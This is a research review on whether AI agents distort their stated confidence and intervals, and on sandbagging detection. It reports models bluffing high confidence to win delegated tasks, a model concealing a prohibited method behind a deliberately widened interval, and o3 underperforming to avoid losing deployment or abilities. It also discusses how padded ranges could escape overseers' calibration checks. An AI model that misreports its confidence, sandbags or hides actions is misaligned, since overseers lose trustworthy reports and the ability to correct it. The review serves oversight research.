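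The Brier score alone fails this condition. At a stated confidence of 30%, a right answer loses 0.49 points and a wrong one loses 0.09. A model with a 30% chance of success therefore loses 0.21 points on average if it tries and reports its confidence honestly, but nothing if it answers wrongly on purpose and states zero confidence. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average score for honest effort to 0.09, above the zero from sabotage. Doubling the weight of the Brier term then lowers that average to −0.12, so sabotage scores higher again.

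Training a small Qwen model with the doubled term produced mixed results. On a reading task with some of the sources removed, accuracy on hard questions fell to 9.6%, compared with 21% under a reward for correctness alone, while accuracy on easy questions fell from 63% to 53%. On one set of mathematics problems, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers, and on another its accuracy barely changed. Sabotage increases a model's reward when the reward is unsafe, but the model does not always discover this.

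Each safe reward amounts to a weighted mixture of the quizzes that Kalai and colleagues propose as a remedy, set at different thresholds, plus a fixed bonus for being right or wrong that must not favour wrong answers. Rewards whose weights penalized slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models, even though honesty was the best policy under all of them. The interval score penalizes an hour too much width less than an hour too little, so a model trained on it might give ranges that are slightly too wide.

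This analysis covers only single answers that are right or wrong. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their logarithmic interval score as a training reward for forecasts. Doing so would test whether the same approach works for ranges.

### What narrow intervals say about strategy

None of the interval benchmarks varied what a model stood to gain or lose from its range, so none tested for strategic distortion. Their results do count against one simple form of it, in which models choose ranges to minimize the interval score. In *FermiEval*, a standard correction that widens ranges according to past misses improved every model's score at every level tested, so any model that was trying to minimize the score did it badly.

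The token-probability result is more ambiguous. If those probabilities represent GPT-4o-mini's belief, its stated intervals were narrower than its belief implied, which is narrowing in the sense used here. But the narrowing need not be strategic, because the model might be unable to turn its probabilities into a range, or might have learned from human writing how wide ranges usually are.

Raters and reward models that favoured narrow ranges during training may have given a model a habit of producing them regardless of the reader. But the model could also have learned to narrow its ranges only for readers who seem to want confidence, and a benchmark with one fixed prompt would not reveal this dependence on the reader.

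Because models' intervals are generally too narrow, overseers will find deliberate distortion harder to detect. An agent that narrows its ranges to keep a job will look like any other overconfident model. If an agent's honest ranges cover 75% of outcomes, about the figure for GPT-5.4, and its errors are normally distributed, it could widen those ranges by about 40% and look perfectly calibrated.

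## Do models change their stated uncertainty when the incentives change?

A few experiments have varied the payoffs a model faces, and their results seem to conflict. One model often falsely claimed high confidence when such claims won it work, while many others hardly reacted to heavy penalties for wrong answers. The experiments measured single confidence figures, hedging, or the choice between answering and abstaining, but none measured intervals.

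### A model that is told its chances

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play the agent in their Confidence Game, where a user reads the agent's report and decides whether to delegate a task. The prompt gave the model its chance of success on the current task, either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two figures to report. Because the prompt supplied this estimate, poor self-knowledge could not explain a false report.

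A completed task is worth 1.00 to the user. She can do it herself with effort worth 0.50 or delegate it for a fee of 0.10, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The prompt also gave the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and the weight the agent should put on the current fee relative to the next one. Pairing each of 25 combinations of beliefs with each of four weights gave 100 states. In each state, the model faced an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times.

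The model claimed an 85% chance on 56% of the hard tasks. It did so at least half the time in 75 of the 100 states, and 90% of the time in the most extreme state. On easy tasks it reported the truth 98% of the time, so the results can't test the theory's prediction about under-reporting.

The prompt strongly encouraged this by describing the model as a "strategic" agent whose signal need not match its true probability, and by instructing it to maximize its fees. The 56% therefore measures how the model behaves in a role that permits misreporting, and the model might behave differently without that role. Comparing states that differ only in the weight on the current fee gives better evidence of strategic distortion. When that weight rose from 5% to 65%, bluffing on hard tasks rose from about 50% to 65%, although the model's chance of success was the same.

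### How the model departed from the theory

In theory, the agent's best strategy depends on how a failed bluff would affect the user's trust. The table compares how often the model bluffs on hard tasks with the equilibrium rate.

| User's trust | Bluffing rate | Weight on current fee: 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | Model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| | Theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
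| Ends after a failure | Model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| | Theory (average) | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too low to delegate | Model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |
| | Theory | any | any | any | any |

When trust survives a failure, bluffing carries no penalty, so the agent should always bluff. The model did not always bluff, and it bluffed more often at the highest weight, even though the weight should make no difference in this case. When trust ends after a failure, the model's bluffing rate seems to match the theory at the three lower weights, but only on average. The equilibrium rates in those states range from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%.

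The bottom rows are harder to interpret. The equilibrium user never delegates in those states, so the model should gain nothing by bluffing, yet it still bluffed on nearly half of its hard tasks. Some of that bluffing may have benefited the model, because a user who knew its actual bluffing rate would delegate in about half of those states.

Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the fee it expected in each round after each possible report. In about a third of cases, these figures gave the two reports exactly equal value. In the rest, the model chose the report with the higher value 95% of the time. The figures were too pessimistic. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. Where the next fee was guaranteed, it expected to get only 44% of it. When Arghal and colleagues put the model's figures for the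 next round into the theory's decision rule, the rule reproduced the jump in bluffing at the highest weight. But the model wrote the figures and the report in a single response, so it may have fitted some of the figures to a report it already favoured.

The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the payoffs. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the main result comes from the version with the lowest rate. When the model was asked only for a report, its reports changed with the weight on the current fee but not with the user's trust. When it was also asked to predict the user's decisions, its reports changed with the user's trust but not with the fee weight. Arghal and colleagues left out the rates from a sixth version, which didn't explain what the user wanted, because the model often treated a dishonest agent as one that must report the opposite of the truth.

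### Real mathematics questions

Arghal and colleagues also gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions and had it estimate its chance of being right. They asked each question once outside the game and once inside it, where the model could report any confidence from 0 to 1. The comparison covers 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
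|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.9 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy, which fell by 6.1 percentage points while stated confidence rose by 3.5. Arghal and colleagues couldn't find out why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, lifted the limit on response length or removed the instruction to reason.

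Wording alone might explain a rise as small as 3.5 points. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a request for confidence, without changing its meaning, can shift the figure even when the answer stays the same. But if the model detected that it was answering less well in the game, its actual confidence fell while its reported confidence rose, so the distortion was larger than 3.5 points.

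More strikingly, the reports in the game carried less information. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1.0, and 94% were multiples of 0.1, compared with 10% of the plain reports. On 65% of the questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, its confidence in the game was 0.6 or higher. Part of this could be regression to the mean, since the model's figures vary between attempts and a question picked for a low first figure will tend to get a higher second one. Still, if an overseer had accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate among accepted answers would have risen from 13% with the plain reports to 26% in the game.

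### What the bluffing costs the user

Under the payoffs in the first experiment, a user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If she has 100 tasks and half are easy for the agent, an honest agent would gain her 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. An agent that bluffs at the measured rate reports high confidence on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. If she believes every report, she gains about 12.3 on the easy tasks and loses 12.6 on the hard ones, so she does no better than if she had done all the tasks herself.

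Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help her much, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs to pick out the easy tasks. She can work out that a high report now means a success rate of just under 60%, slightly too low to justify delegating. So she does all the tasks herself, which avoids the losses but gives up the 12.5 that an honest agent would have gained her.

Arghal and colleagues made this calculation for every state over two rounds, using the mix of honest and strategic agents that the user expects. On average, a user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Of that loss, 71% (about 48 points) is lost information, which no user can recover. She could recover the other 20 points or so by learning how often agents bluff, provided she is also right about how many are honest and able.

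The loss depends heavily on the agent's ability, because a less able agent has more hard tasks to bluff on. If all agents are strategic, a trusting user is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are the more able type. If all are the less able type, she loses more than five times what she would have gained from an honest agent. If all are the more able type, she still loses 36% of that gain.

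These figures rest partly on assumptions. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second, where about two thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. They also applied the more able agent's bluffing rate to less able agents. When they told the model in 20 of the states that it was less able, its bluffing rate was 11 percentage points lower. This suggests that the estimated loss is too high, but using the prompt that produced the most harmful reports would raise it from 68% to 85%.

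### Penalties that barely change behaviour

Other experiments attach the incentive to the answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on a quiz called RiskEval. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. As in the quizzes that Kalai and colleagues propose, each penalty implies a confidence threshold for answering. The threshold is λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% at the lowest penalty, 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at the highest.

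Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstention changed much with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they kept answering almost all of them. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence on these questions was 51%, far below the level that would justify answering, and its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

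Stated confidence and the abstention rate both stayed flat as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but only the flat abstention rate is a failure. Stated confidence should stay flat, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer more likely to be wrong. It also had no effect on the score, so a model couldn't score higher by distorting it. The abstention rate should have risen, but the models did not act on the uncertainty they had stated.

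When Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence and the correct threshold to decide afterwards whether it should have answered, every model's score on the hard questions improved. But at penalties of 10 or more, all ten average scores were still below zero, the score for never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high to be a safe guide to when to answer. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, was 91% confident on average but rarely right.

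*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would later answer or abstain much better than whether the answer was right. The results are compatible if models abstain on the questions they are least ready to answer but don't abstain more often when the penalty rises. If stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to answer, it is also less surprising that confidence and abstention both stayed flat in RiskEval.

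Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models to maximize their expected score, with a stated penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models never abstained in about 70,000 answers. The most accurate model was wrong about 6% of the time, so at a penalty of 100 it would have lost about five points per question. The models also very rarely abstained on school mathematics problems.

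The exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of these questions without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. So some models abstain more on hard questions when told of a penalty, but the increase is much smaller than it should be under that scoring.

The models sometimes mentioned the penalty in their written reasoning but answered anyway. On an ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a wrong answer would lose points and that the safest reply was "I don't know". It then gave a number, which was wrong.

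### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then included the penalty in the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles, giving each copy a different penalty. The copy trained without a penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the copies abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

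The copy trained with a penalty of 10 first learned to avoid answering, and only later learned which puzzles it could safely answer. About a quarter of the way through training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By the end, this had fallen to about 10%, while it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones.

A larger Qwen model trained on competition mathematics showed the same trade-off. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%, but right answers also fell, from 88.5% to 62.9%, because the model abstained on a third of the problems.

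Mohamadi and colleagues provide the most useful result on whether caution is strategic or habitual. They trained a single model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt, so the model could have learned to adjust its caution to the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over the whole range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained with one fixed penalty, equal to the average of the mixture, did slightly better. The training seems to have produced a roughly constant level of caution, which is closer to a habit than to a strategy. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, cites another training study in which models ignored a confidence threshold stated in the prompt.

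### Praise for caution or for confidence

An incentive can also be social. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the same arithmetic problems to GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the Confidence Game, under two kinds of prompt. One praised the model for hedging when uncertain, and the other praised it for confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

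The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of runs when the prompt praised caution and in 4.2% when it praised confidence. It made four confident errors with the caution prompt and eight with the confidence prompt. These counts are very small. The hedging rates amount to about seven runs out of 48 versus two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The prompts are also close to being instructions about style, so a model could follow them without weighing any reward.

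### Why the results differ

Differences in what the models could gain by misreporting explain part of the conflict. In the Confidence Game, the report determined whether the agent was rewarded, while in RiskEval the stated confidence had no effect on the outcome. A model that distorted its confidence exactly when it stood to gain would bluff in the first experiment and leave its stated confidence unchanged in the second.

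That doesn't explain why models in the quizzes kept answering when abstaining would have earned more. Perhaps models respond more to rewards than to penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites the I-CALM study, in which the choice to answer or abstain depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for an error. The Confidence Game offered a fee for being chosen, while RiskEval offered no reward for abstaining, only a penalty for wrong answers.

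But promised rewards do not always have much effect. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on cognitive tasks and found an average accuracy of 68.1% without a promised payment and 68.6% with one. A model can change the confidence it states, but it may not be able to get more answers right by trying harder. The result also makes it less likely that the fee itself caused the fall in accuracy in the Confidence Game.

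The framing of the decision probably matters too. The main Confidence Game prompt made the model write out the payoff from each report before choosing one. The quizzes added a line about scoring to an ordinary question, and the model had to solve the question, estimate its chance of being right and work out the threshold in one go. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an experiment in which models chose better when researchers posed the decision separately or split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. This would fit DeepSeek-V3's behaviour on the salary problem. Mohamadi and colleagues saw few abstentions even though they told models to maximize their score.

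Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because many models in RiskEval answered even when their stated confidence was well below the threshold for answering. Overconfidence would only explain cases where a model's confidence justified answering, such as when it was 99.5% sure and the penalty was 100.

The experiments also used different models. Arghal and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-120b, which neither quiz experiment included, so the tendency to bluff may be specific to that model. Testing gpt-oss-120b on RiskEval and the RiskEval models in the Confidence Game would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task. All three experiments used models older than GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, and newer models may be better at acting on stated payoffs.

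The effect of incentives differs less between the two experiments than the headline figures suggest. In the Confidence Game, raising the weight on the current fee from 5% to 65% changed the bluffing rate by about 15 points. On GPQA, raising the penalty from zero to 100 changed GPT-4o's abstention rate by about 16 points. Most of the 56% bluffing rate was already present at the 5% weight, so the role and the wording of the prompt may account for more of it than the payoffs do.

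### No direct test with intervals

No published experiment appears to vary what a model pays for a miss and for width and then measure how wide its intervals are.

The closest evidence comes from *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), which asked nine models to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator and give a 95% interval for each property. In some tasks, the simulator left out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. On those tasks, Claude Fable 5.2's intervals contained the true value 99% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 94%, while the other seven models' intervals contained it between 20% and 62% of the time.

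Asking the models for wider intervals did not help. Explaining a better strategy for the measurements improved their interval scores by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but coverage barely changed. The problem was mostly in the estimates. Claude Opus 5.5's were typically off by about 17%, compared with 0.2% for Astra, whose intervals were similar in width or narrower. A larger penalty for misses would not fix this, because a model that can't gauge its own error can't work out how much to widen its interval.

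The Confidence Game's method would avoid this difficulty, because the experimenter could supply the belief. The prompt might give an agent the belief from the running example and ask for a central 90% interval. It would deduct one point for each hour of width and 5, 20 or 100 points for each hour by which the job falls outside the interval. The honest interval is the same under all three penalties, but an agent that cared only about its score would give a narrower one when the penalty is 5 points and a wider one when it is 100.

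The experiment would also need prompts that change the wording but not the payoffs. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), giving a model more background for its forecasts of experimental results widened its intervals by about 21% on average without improving their coverage. A researcher who added a paragraph about penalties and saw the intervals widen by a similar amount could easily mistake the change for a response to the incentive.

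## What does sandbagging research show about feigned ignorance?

Nobody has tested experimentally whether models widen their confidence intervals for gain, but Anthropic found one case in internal tests of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, according to *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, a forum post on the company's report about the model. The blog post *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* adds that the model did not disclose this and submitted the answer with a deliberately widened interval, which it described in its reasoning as "tight but not implausibly tight". Such cover-ups occurred in under 0.001% of interactions.

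That model hid something it knew, but researchers have looked much more closely at how models hide their abilities. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This worries developers because they use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

An agent that pads its range to look ignorant must also act ignorant, which is the same problem a sandbagger faces. Suppose the agent in the running example believes that the database job will take 83.6 to 116.4 hours but states 67.1 to 132.9. If job after job ends near the middle of its range, or if the agent books its sub-tasks to the hour, the overseer can work out that it knew more than it claimed. To be convincing, the agent would need midpoints that are off by as much as a truly ignorant agent's, which it could achieve by garbling its estimates. It would also have to keep this up.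 *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, a post about work at the UK AI Security Institute, notes that effective sandbagging requires underperforming by a plausible amount, and doing so consistently each time the test is run.

### Aiming for a chosen score

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that people could prompt or train the models of the time to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their general performance. The models could also aim for a chosen score. They were less good at imitating a particular weaker model, and matched its answers only moderately well.

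Tests on newer models have not made this look easier. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer multiple-choice reasoning questions at a set percentage of their ability. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on a weaker model's answers and adjusted how strongly the training affected it until its accuracy met the target. The table gives the share of questions each model got right.

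| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | 23.7% |

At the 60% request, Claude should have got about 58% of the questions right, but it performed as normal. At the next request, it dropped well below the target. The wording of the request mattered a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stayed at about 98% when told to imitate a weak model but fell to 32% when told to answer as a beginner student.

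The trained model came within 1.9 points of its 80% and 60% targets on average, but Gan and colleagues had measured its accuracy at each setting beforehand. When they used the setting for the 60% target on two other benchmarks, the model missed the target by 14.2 points on average. They also rewarded a model for scoring near a requested accuracy, but three such training runs moved its accuracy by less than two points. The model apparently never made the deliberate mistakes that would have earned the reward, so the training had nothing to reinforce.

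### Knowing how well one would have done

A system that wants to feign a plausible level of ability has to know its own chance of success. Suppose a model wants to score s on a test. It believes it can solve each question with probability b, while the true probability is p. If it makes an honest attempt at a share s/b of the questions and fails the rest on purpose, it expects to score s, but it actually scores

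s × p/b

A model that aims to score 40% and estimates its accuracy at 80%, when it is really 50%, will score 25%. An overconfident sandbagger therefore undershoots its target, perhaps by enough to look suspicious.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was the exception, and its overconfidence also fell with each successive model.

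A companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), simulated sandbagging using models' predictions of their own success. The simulation lowered each model's score by failing either the tasks it was least confident about or tasks chosen at random. With either method, every model scored below the weakest model in the study. Claude Opus 4, aiming for GPT-4.1's score, did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. No model chose to sandbag, so the result shows only what would happen if a model relied on its stated probabilities.

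Undershooting disappears when a model can solve every question, because it then has no failures to overlook. Barkan and colleagues point out that the models in the 2024 experiments came fairly close to their targets on tests where they normally scored 100%. For this reason, they recommend including extremely difficult questions in safety tests. But overconfidence can't explain the misses by Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since both normally got about 97% of the questions right. Perhaps these two models could not turn a percentage into a rule for individual questions.

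Models might also learn about their abilities from experience. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. A model earned a dollar if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost a dollar if it accepted and failed. All the models remained overconfident after seeing their own failures, but some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more contracts and made more money.

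The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. This is better evidence than RiskEval's that stated confidence reflects something the model uses, because models in RiskEval kept answering when their own stated probabilities favored not answering. The contracts presented the decision separately from the task, which may have helped the models choose rationally. A model whose stated confidence guides its choices has at least some of what it would need to feign lower confidence.

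### Where the wrong answers fall

Psychologists who test patients for feigned impairment look for scores below chance. On a multiple-choice test, a person who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, and only someone who knows the right answers can reliably avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform, but none of its 12 combinations of model and test conditions scored significantly below chance.

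The models in the table scored below chance. At the lowest accuracy requested of each, Claude and Gemini got 1.2% of the questions right, or three out of 250. For Gemini, that request was for 30%. A model that ignored the questions would have got about 24% or more, because each letter was the right answer at least that often. So both models must have used knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. A sandbagging model can avoid detection by this test if it keeps its score above chance, so a higher score doesn't rule out sandbagging.

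Small models seem to underperform in a cruder way. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, gave three of them 2,000 questions with ten options each. When Llama-3-8B was told to underperform, its accuracy fell from 38% to 22%, and it chose option E 51% of the time. Cacioli then rotated the options so that each letter had different content, and the model still chose E 50% of the time. It answered 72% of questions correctly when the correct option was E, but only 4% when the correct option was A.

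The other two models hardly complied with the instruction, so the pattern comes from one model. That model also failed the main test Cacioli had registered in advance, which required it to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions; it did so on 37%. It favoured a small group of letters overall, but usually changed letters on a given question after rotation.

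Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern after training, without any instruction to underperform. When they lowered Qwen's accuracy to about 50%, 74% of its answers were D. Two Llama models trained the same way drifted towards A instead. None of the ordinary models they tested chose the same letter for more than 30% of its answers.

The trained Qwen model also failed on different questions than a model that was really weaker. At about the same overall accuracy, the trained model solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with 15% for the weaker one, and missed more of the easy ones. Yet two people who sorted the mistakes by type, such as faulty calculation or misreading the question, found the same mix in both models. On tasks that required calling software tools, which have no lettered answers to choose from, the trained model's errors looked much like the weaker model's.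 Gan and colleagues warn that the letter pattern gives little protection against someone who knows that an overseer will look for it.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models without knowing how the models had been trained. A red team prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the hidden ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. The other three models were benign decoys. Two had quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, and the third was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

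A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They classified one of the five models correctly. They gave each decoy a more than 90% chance of sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the team probably exaggerated its percentages. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

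| Method | Result on the sandbaggers | Result on benign models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Oak improved by 8 points on the puzzles, Cedar showed little | Some improved as much or more |
| Probes that read internal activity | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak | Some false alarms |
| Training on one correct example | Restored full performance in both | Sometimes improved by 10 points or more |

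Training on a single correct example worked best, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's puzzles. When they tried it later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, while the trigger raised it by only 13, so the training evidently did more than uncover what Oak was hiding. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging, even where it cannot show whether a model was sandbagging.

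Training does not always remove sandbagging. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports on 2026 experiments in which training recovered only 36% of true ability on mathematics when the supervisor was very weak, down from 88%. In some runs, a model learned to answer correctly during training but could still sandbag afterwards.

The auditing game can't establish a detection rate because it had only one blue team and few models. In an easier trial round, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The red team had trained the underperformance directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason about when to fail. A model that had to decide when to fail might reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, or it might resist attempts to restore its performance.

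### Strategy or confusion?

So far, every model that sandbagged did so because a person had instructed or trained it to. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls this developer-induced sandbagging and distinguishes it from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from what the model itself has learned. The best-known candidates for model-initiated sandbagging are two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3.

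The evidence comes from versions of an experiment in *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024). A model has to take an arithmetic test and comes across a document saying that if it scores above 50%, the developers will not deploy it and will remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose.

In 2026, a group of researchers argued that R1 was mostly confused about what the user wanted. Its written reasoning often raised the question of whether the document was an instruction to do badly. The researchers made two separate changes to the test. One removed a sentence about wanting to see if the model could be deployed and marked the passage on consequences as a note for developers. The other moved that passage into a log of deleted text, which made clear that the policy still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. Sandbagging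 largely disappeared in both R1 and o3, even though neither change added an instruction to do its best.

A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) disputed that o3 had simply read the document as a request to fail. In that work, o3 sandbagged when a high score would keep it from being deployed or make it lose abilities, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. If o3 had read the document as a request to fail, it should have failed in both cases.

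The first group replied that a sentence in the prompt mentioned deployment, so only a threat to deployment would clash with it and cause confusion. The other group then tested prompts without that sentence, with 200 runs for each condition. Under many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged to avoid losing deployment or abilities, but it did not sandbag significantly under any of them when the consequences were unrelated. The first group accepted that this answered the objection and withdrew its strong conclusion about o3.

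They still disagreed about how much the results prove. The first group thought it was strong evidence that two targeted changes had each removed the behaviour. The critic thought that some prompt change can nearly always remove bad behaviour, and claimed only that avoiding consequences partly explained o3's behaviour. Confusion remains the better-supported explanation for R1, but nobody seems to have varied the consequences for R1 in the same way.

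Reading a model's reasoning may not settle such cases. Late in one training run, OpenAI found that a model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that the company had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in a test. Some of the examples come from this same arithmetic test.

The critic's experiment is set up like the test for strategic distortion, in that it changes the consequences but not the task. The dispute shows how a stated consequence can also hint at what the overseer wants. For example, an agent told that the overseer will reassign any job whose range goes above 110 hours might take this as a request for a lower figure. An overseer testing for distortion would need to include some consequences that give the agent nothing to gain, as the o3 experiments did.

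Models have also underperformed in a milder way without being trained or prompted to do so. In another 2026 study, researchers rewrote 494 medical questions so that the user seemed to be a criminal or a fraud, and compared the answers with answers to innocent versions that were equally wordy. Excluding refusals, the models gave the apparent wrongdoers less detailed advice, but that advice was no less likely to be correct. The effect was small and inconsistent, and it did not appear in coding tasks or, with one possible exception, in multiple-choice tests. It may be a partial refusal that the models did not disclose.

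Withholding detail in this way resembles padding an interval more than giving wrong answers does. An agent that states a padded range of 70 to 130 hours tells the overseer less than it knows, but it says nothing false if it labels the range "at least 90%" instead of "90%".

### From test scores to intervals

Sandbagging studies measure whether answers are right, but an agent that feigns ignorance by giving a wide range is usually right, so the overseer has no wrong answers to examine. The method that worked best in the auditing game, which gives the model one correct example, is also hard to apply to ranges because nobody can write an example of the correct width without knowing what the agent knows. Training on the interval score would narrow padded ranges, but it would also widen the ranges of an agent that was honestly overconfident, so a change in width after training would not reveal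 the cause.

An overconfident sandbagger scores below its target and attracts attention, but poor self-knowledge can also hide padding. An overconfident agent's ranges start out too narrow, so padding them may produce the right coverage, as with the agent that doubled its range to avoid blame. The padding would show up as excess coverage only if the agent knew itself well.

The patterns in wrong answers suggest also checking whether an agent gives wider ranges for harder jobs. An agent that is really ignorant should, while one that is pretending might take a shortcut, such as adding the same margin to every range. But the small Qwen model trained on ranges of a fixed width did something similar with no apparent motive to pretend, as did the students who gave much the same range at every confidence level. A uniform margin would therefore be a reason to investigate an agent, but only weak evidence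 that it was hiding anything.

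## What can a calibration record reveal?

An agent's record can show that it pads its time ranges, even when no single answer is wrong. Once enough jobs have finished, the overseer can count how often the actual time fell outside the stated range. If 90% ranges miss much more or much less often than one time in ten, they are too narrow or too wide, whatever the reason.

A short record proves little. Suppose the overseer wants a test that flags a calibrated agent at most 5% of the time and catches a miscalibrated one 80% of the time. If the nominal level is p₀ and the actual coverage is p₁, it needs about

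n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

finished jobs. The table applies this to the running example, in which the agent's honest 90% range is 83.6 to 116.4 hours. The first and last rows give exact counts, because the formula is unreliable for short records.

| Stated range (hours) | Actual coverage | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 68% | 20 |
| 87.2 to 112.8 | 80% | about 70 |
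| 84.9 to 115.1 | 87% | about 670 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | about 150 |
| 67.1 to 132.9 (double width) | 99.9% | 29 |

The last row is easy to check. A calibrated agent has a 4.7% chance of completing 29 jobs without a miss, so a run that long with no misses is enough to flag an agent that doubles the width of its intervals. Detecting an agent that cuts 1.3 hours from each end would take about 670 jobs, and few overseers will wait that long.

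These counts apply only if the jobs are independent and the overseer tests once, at the end. If one slow server delays ten jobs, the overseer learns little more from them than from one delayed job. An overseer that repeats the test after every job will eventually flag far more than 5% of calibrated agents.

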